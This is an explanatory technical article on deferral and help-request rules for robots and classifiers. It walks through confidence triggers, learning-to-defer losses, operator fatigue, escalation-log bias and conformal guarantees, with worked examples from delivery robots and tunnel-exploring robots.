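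A trigger must also fire early enough for someone to step in. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network to read a policy's internal state, using the steps before each failure rather than after it. They set its alarm threshold to limit false alarms and catch a minimum share of failures before they happened. Both targets were met in every run where the method could certify a threshold. On tasks new to the detector, however, the limit on false alarms held in only 40 to 86% of such runs, compared with 0 to 21% for rival methods. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this weakness by training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered scenes, which can make it more reliable when conditions change.

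### What requests catch and what corrections catch

Confidence-based autonomy, an algorithm first published in 2009, combines a robot's requests for help with unprompted corrections from a person watching it. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) tested it on a simulated highway, where a car travelling at 60 miles per hour had to get through slower traffic by choosing whether to stay in its lane, move left or move right.

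The car asks for help when a scene is *unfamiliar* or *ambiguous*. A scene is unfamiliar if its distance from the nearest training example is at least three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. It is ambiguous if the car's confidence is at or below a threshold, which the program sets to the average confidence of the car's past mistakes near the same decision boundary. The confidence test alone is not enough, because a classifier can be very confident in an empty region surrounded by training examples.

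The teacher can also correct the car after a mistake. The program attaches the correction to the scene in which the car chose the wrong action, not to the later moment when the teacher noticed. For instance, if the car gets too close to the one ahead, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes earlier.

| How the training examples were chosen | Examples needed | Share of time touching another car after training |
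|---|---|---|
| The teacher judged what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The car asked, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The car asked, with a threshold for each boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| The car asked and the teacher corrected | 703 | 0% |

With requests alone, the car eventually stopped asking but still hit other cars. Most collisions happened when it changed lanes too close to another vehicle and touched its bumper. The car didn't ask about these moves because it was confident in them, but corrections eliminated the collisions.

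Learning from corrections alone required fewer examples than combining corrections with requests for help, but the car had to make each mistake before the teacher could correct it. It had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 when it could also ask. Early in training, when most scenes were new, requests prevented many errors. They supplied 83% of all the examples in the combined method, but the car seldom asked towards the end, and corrections made up 73% of the last 100 examples.

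The only teacher was one of the researchers, and the simulator paused whenever the car asked for help. For the test with corrections alone, the researchers also slowed the simulator from five frames per second to two so that the teacher could keep up. A remote operator with dozens of robots has neither advantage and would probably miss more of the confident errors.

### Where a label teaches most and where a mistake costs most

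Active learning aims to collect the labels that will most improve the policy. A deployed robot needs help where a mistake would have serious consequences, whether or not the answer teaches it anything. A measure of uncertainty that works well for one of these purposes can work poorly for the other.

The scores that Keller and colleagues tested, for example, were weak at picking out failures within a task but useful for choosing new demonstrations. After 75 requests, policies trained on the chosen demonstrations succeeded 62 to 66% of the time, compared with 55% when the choice was random. Some of this advantage came from avoiding repeats, since only about 46 of the 75 random requests produced a demonstration that the policy didn't already have.

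The two purposes can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a delivery robot sees a dark object on the pavement and judges that it has a 50% chance of being a bag and a 50% chance of being a box. Later it reaches a tram track and is 97% sure that no tram is coming. The entropy is 1 bit for the object and 0.19 bits for the track, so an active learner would ask about the object. But the robot will steer around the object in either case, so the answer would make no difference to the trip.

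At the track, suppose that a collision has a loss of 10,000, waiting for the next signal has a loss of 20 and getting a reliable answer from an operator has a loss of 2. Crossing without asking has an expected loss of 0.03 × 10,000 = 300, so without an answer the robot would do better to wait, for a loss of 20. With an answer, it can cross immediately 97% of the time and has to wait only 3% of the time, for an average loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, not counting the loss from asking. The answer therefore reduces the expected loss by 19.4, much more than the 2 that asking adds, even though it will usually confirm what the robot already believed.

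This saving is the *expected value of perfect information*. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (Hughes, Bull and colleagues, 2022) uses it to decide when engineers should inspect a structure such as a bridge. An engineer inspects the structure if knowing its condition is worth more than the cost of the inspection, and the result also becomes a training label.

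In their earlier work, this rule improved maintenance decisions more quickly, but performance later declined as the training data became less representative. The cases that matter to a decision are often only a subset of the informative ones, so choosing cases by their value to the decision can skew the data more than choosing them by uncertainty. Classifiers that learned what typical data from each condition look like were vulnerable to this skew, while those that learned only to tell the conditions apart were much more robust.

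A robot company can use separate rules for asking for help and for choosing what to label. Its robots can ask for help based on how serious a mistake would be, while its engineers choose stored recordings to label, some because the policy was unsure and others at random.

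## When should a robot defer to a person?

In the tram-track example, we assumed that the operator's answer would be reliable. If the operator's video had frozen, the answer might have been worse than the robot's own estimate. A *deferral rule* determines, case by case, whether the machine or the person answers, and it works best if it accounts for the abilities of both.

The classic rule looks only at the machine. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition programs that can decline to classify a doubtful case. Let p be the probability that the program's best answer is right, and count a mistake as a loss of 1. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − p. If declining always has the same loss, d, the program should decline whenever

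p < 1 − d

If an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty d of 0.2, the rule is a confidence trigger, and the robot declines any case where its confidence is below 0.80. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of declined cases. But when a robot declines, a person has to answer, and that person may also be wrong. Using a constant d means assuming that operators are equally good at every kind of case.

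### Comparing the robot with the operator

*Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, replaces that constant with the person's chance of being right on the case at hand. The robot should defer when

P(operator is right | x) − c > p

Here x is what the robot has recorded about the case, and c is the penalty for asking, where the penalty for a mistake is 1. If c is 0.05, asking 20 times is as bad as making one mistake.

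Suppose a delivery robot meets a scaffold at night, and its operator has only a poor video link. On another day, in good light, the robot meets a police officer directing traffic by hand.

| | Scaffold, poor video | Police officer, clear video |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Operator's chance of being right | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Operator's chance minus the cost of asking | 0.50 | 0.94 |
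| Deferral rule | Act | Defer |
| Confidence threshold of 0.80 | Defer | Act |

The threshold gives the wrong decision in both cases. No other value would correct both, because the threshold would have to be 0.60 or lower for the robot to act at the scaffold and above 0.90 for it to defer to the operator about the police officer.

The ratio c is the loss from asking divided by the loss from a mistake, so it is smaller when a mistake would be more serious. At the tram track, asking had a loss of 2 and a collision had a loss of 10,000. This made c only 0.0002, so an operator even slightly better than the robot would be worth asking.

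The operator can be right more often than the best possible program because p depends on what the robot has recorded. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that a person with extra information can beat the best predictor. For example, an operator might hear a siren that the robot's software doesn't process.

A company can also change what the operator sees. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues let the system choose who should answer and what extra information to get for that person. It picks the combination with the lowest expected loss, including all fees. Suppose a second camera would raise the operator's chance of success at the scaffold from 0.55 to 0.80 and add another 0.05 in fees. Deferring with the second camera would be worth 0.70, and the robot should no longer act alone.

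### Where learning to defer came from

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the approach under the name "learning to defer". Its example is a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising tumours without pigment and has low confidence on them. If the program deferred based only on its own confidence, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its low confidence.

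They also proved that Chow's kind of rule is a special case of theirs. If the person's expected loss is the same on every case, training a system to defer is equivalent to training it to decline, given a suitable penalty. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, because data on real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

### A loss that teaches a network to defer

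An engineer doesn't know the two probabilities in the deferral rule, so a network has to learn from examples when to defer. The aim is to minimise the number of mistakes that the network and the person make together, but a small change to the network usually leaves that number unchanged, so it can't guide training. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaced the count with a smooth loss.

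Their network has an output for each possible answer and one more for deferral. A standard formula turns the outputs into shares that add up to 1. For a training example with true answer y and the person's answer m, the loss is

L = −log s(y) − 1[m = y] log s(defer)

where s(y) is the share of the true answer and s(defer) the share of deferral. The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, which is large when the true answer has a small share. In the second term, 1[m = y] equals 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Training therefore increases the share of deferral only on examples that the person got right. On those examples the two terms compete, since the shares can't both grow indefinitely.

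Let q be the person's chance of being right on a given kind of case. The loss is lowest when each answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + q and deferral's share is q / (1 + q). Choosing the largest share therefore gives the same result as comparing the best answer's chance of being right with the person's. For the police officer, the robot's best answer gets 0.90 / 1.99 = 0.45 and deferral gets 0.99 / 1.99 = 0.50, so the network defers. At the scaffold, the shares are 0.39 and 0.35, so it answers.

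This property, called *consistency*, means that the network that minimises the smooth loss makes the same decisions as the one that minimises mistakes. The guarantee applies to a network that can represent any function and is trained on unlimited data. A small network trained on few examples may still defer at the wrong times.

The formula above assumes that asking carries no penalty. A more general version weights each option by how far its penalty is below the largest one. If the penalty for asking is 0.05 and the person is right, the true answer has a weight of 1, deferral has 0.95 and wrong answers have 0.

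Mozannar and Sontag also tested a loss they based on earlier work by Madras and colleagues, and proved that it was not consistent. A network trained with this loss on a set of photographs never deferred. Its loss on the training pictures fell towards zero while the simulated person's stayed constant, so the network always looked like the better choice.

### How it compares with confidence

The main competing method in the experiments was stronger than Chow's rule. It trains a classifier, trains a second network to predict whether the person will be right, and defers if the person's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. But the classifier's training ignores which cases the person handles well. A small network that can't learn every kind of case should concentrate on those the person handles badly, which requires training the classifier together with the part that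 decides when to defer.

| Task | The person | Accuracy with the new loss | Accuracy of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of ten kinds of object, 2,000 training examples | Simulated: perfect on five kinds, guesses on the rest | 70.1% | 62.3% |
| The same kinds of photo, with human answers for 5,000 training images | Simulated from real annotators' answers | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Abusive language in tweets | Simulated: less accurate on African-American English | 92.9% | 92.4% |

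The advantage was largest when data were scarce. With all 50,000 training photos, it averaged about one percentage point across a range of simulated people. The difference on tweets was within the margin of error.

On the photos with human answers, the new method was more accurate partly because it deferred more often, passing 48% of cases to the person compared with the rival's 21%. It gained 1.2 points of accuracy for 27.8 extra points of deferral, or 0.043 points of accuracy per point of deferral. If each request carried a penalty larger than 0.043, the rival would have done better overall. With a penalty of 0.05, for instance, the rival would have scored 94.1 and the new method 93.9. However, Mozannar and Sontag trained both methods with no penalty for deferring, so the new method might have deferred less if they had included one.

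They also compared both methods with a simple confidence threshold, using chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who was usually more accurate on images that showed a medical support device. Whatever share of cases the system deferred, the new loss did best and the threshold did worst. The threshold matched the rival method only when the radiologist was equally accurate on all images, which is the assumption behind Chow's constant d.

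### Calibrated estimates and several operators

To subtract the cost of asking, a company needs an accurate estimate of the operator's chance of being right, as well as knowing whether the operator or the robot is more likely to be right. An estimate is *calibrated* if, for example, operators are right in 80% of the cases where it gives them an 80% chance. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, an engineer can calculate the operator's chance, q, from the share the network gives to deferral, s, using q = s / (1 − s). But if a trained network gives deferral a share of 0.6, this formula puts the operator's chance at 150%.

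*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) describes the later work, including a loss by Verma and Nalisnick that treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. The deferral output can then directly estimate the operator's chance of being correct. Verma, Nalisnick and Daniel Barrejón later extended this loss, and Mozannar and Sontag's, to several people by adding a deferral output for each person.

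Mao and colleagues designed a wider family of losses for this case, in which each person can have a different fee and accuracy. They proved guarantees for the limited set of functions that a particular kind of network can represent. A robot company could use such a system to send a blocked lane to one operator and a question about a school bus to another. The system would have to learn each new operator's strengths from a few answers, a problem that *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses.

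### What the training data must contain

Mozannar and Sontag's loss requires the input, the true answer and the person's answer for every training example. An escalation log seldom has all three. In the earlier example of 10,000 encounters, operators answered 500 cases, so the log has no operator's answer for the other 9,500. It would hold the true answer only where later evidence, such as footage from a bus camera, had settled it.

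An engineer might fill the gap by treating the operator's answer as the truth. Then m always equals y, so the second term of the loss applies to every example and the network learns that the operator is always right. With the operator's chance at 1, the deferral rule becomes

1 − c > p

This is Chow's rule again, with a confidence threshold of 0.95 if the penalty for asking is 0.05, so the network the engineer trained to defer would act as a confidence trigger. The training would also have treated the remote agent's "No" about the school bus in Austin as a correct answer.

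### Paying for fewer answers

One way to relax the requirement is to collect only some people's answers. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, start with examples whose true answers are known and choose which experts to ask about each one. For every example, the program does the following:

1. It picks one expert at random, with equal chances.
2. It considers all the deferral rules that still fit the answers so far and measures how much they disagree about this expert on this example.
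3. It asks the expert with a probability equal to that disagreement.
4. It gives the answer a weight of 1 divided by the chance of collecting it.

With two experts and a disagreement of 0.2, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the answer gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10. It counts for itself and for the nine similar answers that, on average, the program didn't request.

The team compared the budgeted method with asking every expert about every example, using ten public datasets. Each simulated expert was perfect on one class and guessed on the others. The budgeted method reached comparable accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries. The accuracy is the more useful finding, because part of the reduction in queries follows from the design. The method allows at most one query per example, which limits the share to 50% with two experts and to 4% with the 26 experts in a test on letters of the alphabet.

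A robot company could use this method on stored recordings if it knew the true answers, but not on old escalations, because the robots' triggers had already determined which cases operators saw. Montreuil and colleagues' method is similarly limited because it needs the true answer and each expert's unaided answer for every example, though it can train with some of the extra information missing.

### Filling in missing answers

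*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) deals with expert answers that are already missing. Its method trains a model of each expert alongside the machine's classifier and the component that chooses whether the classifier or an expert answers. It uses the expert models to estimate the probabilities of the missing answers, retrains everything on the completed data and repeats the two steps, a procedure called *expectation–maximisation*.

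In a test with images of 100 kinds of objects, each of two simulated experts classified images correctly in half of the broad categories and misclassified 50% of the images in the others. The researchers removed some of the experts' answers at random. They then measured accuracy as the machine's share of cases rose from none to all, and averaged the results into a score out of 100.

| Share of experts' answers missing | Filling in the answers | Skipping experts with no answer |
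|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| 30% | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| 70% | 71.2 | 67.7 |

The method also helped with real annotators. On tissue images labelled by two people, it scored 88.4 with 70% of the answers missing, compared with 87.1 for skipping. On images of mouse bones, it did better with 70% of the answers missing than with none. The researchers attribute this mainly to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images, so a complete record could lead the method to favour the wrong person.

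These results are encouraging for a company whose operators each see only some cases. But Nguyen and colleagues removed answers at random and knew the truth in every case. In the log of 10,000 encounters, 95% of the operator's answers are missing, including all those for cases where the robot was confident. A model of the operator would have to guess the answers for confident cases from the answers for doubtful ones, and the log could not be used to check those guesses.

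In the same study, a system with no limit on anyone's workload sent 46% of all tissue images to the most accurate of three annotators, while the machine handled about a quarter. Dividing the human work evenly lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. The even split may still be the better policy, because the test did not account for fatigue. Nguyen and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50.

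### Operators who change during a shift

A deferral rule can become wrong within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If an operator's chance of being right about the police officer fell from 0.99 to 0.90, deferring would be worth 0.85, so the robot should act.

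*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) accounts for tiredness by adding the person's accumulated workload to the system's inputs. It assumes that the person's performance follows curves from psychology. Mou and colleagues don't choose a curve in advance. They give their network the person's recent record of right and wrong answers, and it learns how accuracy tends to change over a session.

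In the main test, the researchers gave sequences of 50 photos to a system that could defer to a simulated person, whose accuracy was modeled on that of one of three real annotators. Compared with a standard method that ignored time, the new method raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the three annotators. When the researchers replayed each annotator's 200 real answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest, 0.8 points, could have been due to chance.

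Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. When the researchers withheld all feedback about recent answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when the person departed from the pattern, and it raised the system's accuracy by as much as 0.58 points during a sudden drop of 15 percentage points.

The method also improved results on chest X-rays, where the simulated radiologist tired over the day and week. The researchers exaggerated this fatigue to make differences between methods easier to see, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much the method would help in a real hospital.

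Training required the person's answer and the correct answer at every step, but in use the system got feedback on whether the person was right only for the cases it deferred. If the robot stops asking a tired operator, it gets no evidence that the operator has recovered after a break. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that must learn entirely from feedback on the cases they defer.

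### When one answer changes the next question

Most tests of these methods use one-shot classification, in which the system or a person labels a picture and the answer has no effect on the next picture. But a robot's decision changes where it will be a few seconds later, what it will see there and whether an operator can still help.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a narrow alley. Driving in is safe with probability 0.95, and an operator's choice would be safe with probability 0.97. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05, it is worth 0.92, so under the one-shot rule the robot drives in. But the alley has a tight corner, where the robot's chance of getting through is 0.70 and the operator's is 0.85. Asking at the corner is the better option and is worth 0.80, so entering the alley is worth only 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If the operator, when asked at the entrance, would send the robot round the block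 with no further difficulty, asking there is still worth 0.92, which is more than entering.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) presents a method for choices like this. At each step, the method estimates whether deferring now would lead to a better outcome than waiting until the next step, allowing for possible later deferrals. It can therefore call for a person before the difficult moment arrives. The estimates require a model of how actions change the patient's condition or, for a robot, the street.

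Control may also pass between the robot and the person several times. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) points out that the value of involving a partner can change with the state of the task, whereas learning to defer usually treats each decision as a single choice of who should answer.

Some robot studies have begun to include these effects. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a household robot that helps the same person over several days and can ask what that person wants. One version treats a question as a deferral, while the main version uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for each question. The robot stores the answers, so a question in the morning can improve its help in the afternoon. Robots that could ask gave more accurate help than those that always guessed.

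The team's measure of success is accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 70% of the time without asking scores 0.70. One that asks a question at every fifth step must be right 84% of the time to get the same score, so each question must produce 0.7 extra correct actions to keep the score from falling. That is 14 times the penalty of 0.05 per question used for the scaffold and the police officer, and a company that adopted this measure would end up with robots that rarely ask.

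*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for tunnel-exploring robots that learns to predict both sides of the deferral rule, which are how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after an operator steps in. The robot decides whether to ask based on the expected reward over the following steps, so a request can be worthwhile even if its benefit comes later. In simulation and with a physical robot, the method made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary requests. It gave novices better support without making experienced operators less effective.

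## Can a robot learn when to ask from its own log?

A company can use its escalation log to teach its robots when to ask, but the log contains answers only for cases that the robots' confidence trigger selected. In a robot-gated fleet, the log can show that a request was unnecessary, because the operator approved the robot's plan, but not that a robot failed to ask when it should have. Training on such a log therefore tends to reduce the number of requests.

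### One round of retraining

In the delivery fleet example, 10,000 monthly encounters produced 500 help requests. There were 150 robot errors among those requests and 95 confident errors in the other encounters. Engineers now retrain the policy on the 500 answers, and the new policy gets every case of those kinds right. It also becomes more confident, so the next month, with the same mix of encounters, it requests help in only 100.

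| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 100 |
| Robot errors in the log | 150 | 0 |
| Errors the robots acted on | 95 | 95 |
| Share of all errors missing from the log | 39% | 100% |

The retraining helped operators, who had 400 fewer cases to answer. But people on the pavement would notice no difference, because operators had already stopped the 150 errors that the new policy no longer makes. The next round of training has only 100 new examples, and none of them is a confident error. An engineer who saw 100 requests with no mistakes might reasonably conclude that the robots were asking too often and lower the confidence threshold.

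Retraining can also increase the number of errors that robots act on. Suppose the new policy is wrong in 2% of the 400 cases that it no longer passes to an operator. The robots then act on 8 errors that operators used to catch, which brings the total to 103. Requests still fall by 80%, and Serve and Baemin have reported a fall in interventions as progress.

### Answers only when the robot asks

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem without robots. In one example, a battery-powered sensor can classify a signal itself or send it to a more accurate model on a server. The sensor learns the correct answer only if it sends the signal. This is an *online learning* problem because cases arrive one at a time and the program has to learn while it works. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) notes that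 other researchers have studied the reverse, where the program sees the answer only when it acts.

The program starts with a list of N candidate rules. Each rule either answers a case or asks for help, and one rule on the list always asks. For every case, the program does the following:

1. It checks what each remaining rule would do. If all of them would ask, it asks.
2. Otherwise it tosses a weighted coin. With probability p it asks anyway, sees the correct answer and strikes out every rule that would have answered wrongly.
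3. If the coin doesn't call for help, it gives one of the answers that the remaining rules propose.

A confidence trigger has no equivalent of the coin toss. The program, by contrast, keeps tossing the coin even when all the other rules agree on an answer, because the rule that always asks never makes a mistake and so stays on the list. Every case therefore has a chance of at least p of getting a correct answer, which satisfies overlap. A rule that mistakes fresh concrete for dry pavement will eventually be removed from the list. If p is 1%, the chance that it makes 460 such mistakes without a single check is about 1%.

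Gangrade and colleagues compare the program with the best rule on the list in hindsight, meaning the one that makes no mistakes and asks least often. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, they proved that

mistakes ≤ N log N / p

requests beyond those of the best rule ≤ pT

where T is the number of cases. With p = √(N/T), both limits grow roughly as √(NT). If the number of cases quadruples, the limits about double, so mistakes and extra requests become a smaller share of the total. No method can avoid the trade-off between them, because the worst-case number of mistakes multiplied by the worst-case number of extra requests has to grow at least in proportion to T. A program that makes a tenth of the extra requests may have to accept ten times as many mistakes.

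These limits describe growth over long periods and are of little use for a single month. With 100 rules, 10,000 encounters and 95% certainty, the full formula allows about 75,000 mistakes, more than the number of encounters. In tests on photographs and gas-sensor readings, a variant of the method did far better, making few mistakes beyond those of the best rule and hardly any extra requests. But all 600 rules made mistakes, so Gangrade and colleagues had to relax the second step and strike out a rule only after it had erred on more than a small share of the checked cases. A robot company would have the same difficulty. If every useful rule is sometimes wrong, the best rule without mistakes is the one that always asks, so a guarantee that the robot will ask not much more often than that rule is worthless.

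### Answers that wait in a queue

Operators are also busy, so they may answer a robot late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a study at KTH in Stockholm, addresses both problems together. Its system either lets a language model answer a question or adds the question to a queue for experts. The system learns whether the model was right only after an expert has handled the question, and each question it adds to the queue makes later ones wait longer.

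The system sorts the model's answers into K levels of confidence, for instance by how many of 20 attempts gave the same answer. It doesn't know at first how accurate the model is at each level. It should defer when

loss from an error × (1 − accuracy at this level) > loss from deferring now

The right-hand side includes the expert's time and the delay to later questions, so it grows with the queue. When many questions are waiting, the system relies more on the model. A robot fleet using this rule would act alone more often during an event like San Francisco's power cut.

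The study's algorithm, KL-PBD, calculates the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the answers so far and uses that instead of its best estimate. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a review has a loss of 0.25 and the queue adds nothing. The system should then defer at any level where the model is right less than 75% of the time. If experts have reviewed 20 answers at one level and 18 were right, the best estimate is 90%. But for a run of 10,000 questions, the algorithm's lower limit is 39%, so it keeps deferring. After 200 reviews with 180 right, the limit is 77% and it stops deferring.

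A system that used the best estimate could stop deferring much too soon. If the true accuracy were 60% and the first reviewed answer happened to be right, the estimate would be 100%. The system would then stop deferring at that level, get no more reviewed answers and never correct the estimate. In 100 runs on a set of mathematics problems, a version with this weakness had a *regret* (the extra loss compared with an ideal system given the accuracies from the start) of between 11 and 10,658. The runs that deferred least tended to have the most regret. KL-PBD averaged about 300 on the same problems.

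Over T questions, KL-PBD's regret grows at most roughly as √(KT), or as K log T if no level's accuracy is very close to the cutoff. The regret per question therefore shrinks towards zero, and the researchers proved that no algorithm can do much better. However, they relied on the strict assumptions that the questions are independent of each other, the losses are known and the experts are always right. The last assumption would not hold for the remote agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin.

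The ideal system in the comparison also uses only the average accuracy at each level. In the delivery fleet, the robots are right in 99% of their confident cases. With the losses above, KL-PBD would soon determine that this accuracy is high enough and let the robots act, and they would still make the 95 errors. If an error had a loss of 50 instead, the cutoff would be 99.5% and the algorithm would send all 9,500 confident cases to operators. With either loss, it would not identify which 95 cases needed help.

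It is more useful when answers at a given level of agreement are, on the whole, less reliable than the score suggests. On medical exam questions, when all 20 attempts agreed on an answer, it was right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another. A system that took the agreement score at face value had 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious version of KL-PBD.

### Dividing by the chance of feedback

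Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed a trigger for robots that adjusts itself from occasional feedback. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts a range around each action the robot proposes and requests help when the range becomes wide. The aim is for the person's action to fall outside the range in only a chosen share of steps, α. In simplified form, the width q changes after each step as follows:

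qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ / pₜ)(errₜ − α) obsₜ

Here γ sets the size of the adjustment. The term obsₜ is 1 if a person gave an action at step t and 0 if not, and errₜ is 1 if that action fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The probability of getting feedback, pₜ, covers both the robot's requests and unprompted interventions, as the escalation probability does.

Suppose the robot proposes steering 10 degrees to the left and q is 4 degrees, so the range runs from 6 to 14. The person steers 16 degrees, which is outside the range. If α is 0.1, γ is 1 degree and the chance of feedback is 0.2, q grows by (1 / 0.2) × 0.9 = 4.5 degrees. If the person had steered 12 degrees, which is inside the range, q would have shrunk by 0.5 degrees. Feedback arrives in a fifth of the steps and counts five times as much, so on average q moves as if the person had answered every time. But q makes large jumps when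 feedback is rare. With a chance of 0.01, one miss would add 90 degrees to q.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to a goal, and the expert changed the goal partway through. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps with expert help rose from about 20% to 60%, compared with about 30% for a trigger based mainly on disagreement between policies. On a real arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard, the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger's help requests increased, and after retraining its zigzag was clearer than the other methods'. It had no particular advantage when the expert's behavior stayed the same.

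### What the guarantee covers

ConformalDAgger comes with a limit on how far the share of misses can be from α. If γ stays constant, the limit simplifies to

|share of misses − α| ≤ B / (γT) + 1 / (p_min T)

where B is the largest error the robot can make, T the number of steps and p_min the smallest chance of feedback at any step. Both terms shrink as T grows.

Zhao and colleagues state this for any sequence of cases, as if it held in every run. But their proof averages over the random arrival of feedback, so it supports a claim only about the average over many runs. For example, with 100 steps, a feedback chance of 0.1 and B ten times as large as γ, the formula limits the gap to 0.2. But in about one run in 38,000, no feedback arrives, so the range never changes and the correct action could fall outside it at every step. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction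 with Intermittent Feedback*, describe the guarantee for a closely related method as "expected long-term coverage", which is also the best reading here.

The proof also requires feedback to be missing at random, but people supervising robots react to stalls and overlook errors that look like progress. Suppose a person gives feedback on 20% of the steps where the range is right but only 5% of those where it is wrong, while the formula assumes 20% throughout. The adjustments then balance out when the range is wrong in 31% of steps, although the target was 10%.

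The limit also gets weaker as feedback becomes rare. For 10,000 steps, again with B ten times as large as γ, it works out as follows:

| Smallest chance of feedback | Largest average gap from the target |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 1.1 points |
| 0.001 | 10.1 points |
| 0.0001 | No limit |

When a robot's range is narrow, it is confident and doesn't ask, so the chance of feedback is only the chance that someone steps in unprompted. If nobody ever does, that chance is zero, the formula divides by zero and the proof no longer applies. The range also stays the same width, so a robot that starts out overconfident remains overconfident. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that the gap may be large on short runs if the robot hardly ever asks and people seldom step in.

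The main experiments avoided the problem because the simulated expert had a 20% chance of giving unprompted feedback at every step. In the whiteboard test, the interface imitated such interventions by prompting the person at random 20% of the time, so this feedback was similar to an audit sample. A driverless taxi fleet that nobody watches would have no such feedback unless the company arranged it.

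*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets no unprompted feedback. In each round, the system either acts on a set of possible answers or asks for the correct one, so it never finds out whether an answer it acted on was right. Over T rounds, it asks at random in a share T^(−1/3) of them. For the fleet's 10,000 encounters, that is 464 random questions, which would reveal about four of the 95 confident errors.

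The system then produces a set containing the correct answer in an average share of rounds of at least

β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where β is a target that the company chooses and m is the number of thresholds the system can choose from. Rounds with a question count as failures. With a target of 90% and 32 thresholds, the formula promises only 68% after 10,000 rounds and 85% after a million, though the system usually did better in tests. The researchers also proved that a more selective way of choosing when to ask can't improve the worst-case guarantee.

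That guarantee assumes that the robot's actions don't influence which cases come next, which is rarely true on a street. It also covers only whether the set contains the correct action, so a robot with three actions in its set still has to pick one.

### A help policy trained on recordings

Jiang and colleagues trained CSIRO's help policy for tunnel robots with *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from stored data without trying new actions during training. The data came from 134 simulated exploration episodes, and the team added interventions generated by a model of novice and expert operators. At each step the policy chooses between carrying on and sending an alert.

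Under the team's reward rule, the robot earns 1 point for exploring new ground and loses 1 for making no progress. An alert that leads to help and progress earns 6 to 11 points, depending on the area gained. If help brings no progress, the robot loses a point. If nobody responds and the robot gets moving anyway, it loses a point. If nobody responds and it stays stuck, it gains a point because the alert was justified.

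In offline training, the network may overestimate the value of an action that is rare in the recordings, and it can't correct the mistake by trying the action. The team therefore used *conservative Q-learning*, which lowers the estimated value of such actions. This precaution is sensible in the tunnels, but it could backfire with the log of a robot-gated fleet, where robots rarely ask for help while confident. The method would make them even less likely to do so.

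Unlike an escalation log, the tunnel recordings also include how much ground the robot has explored at every step, whether or not anyone helps. The network can therefore learn what happens when the robot carries on alone. Few robots have such a convenient measure, since a robot can make steady progress towards the wrong door.

The team then tested the policy with 20 people and a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each person supervised three ten-minute missions while also checking objects that the robot had detected. One mission had no alerts, and in another the learned policy sent them. The third used a simple rule, which sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

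| Average per mission | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Share of alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |

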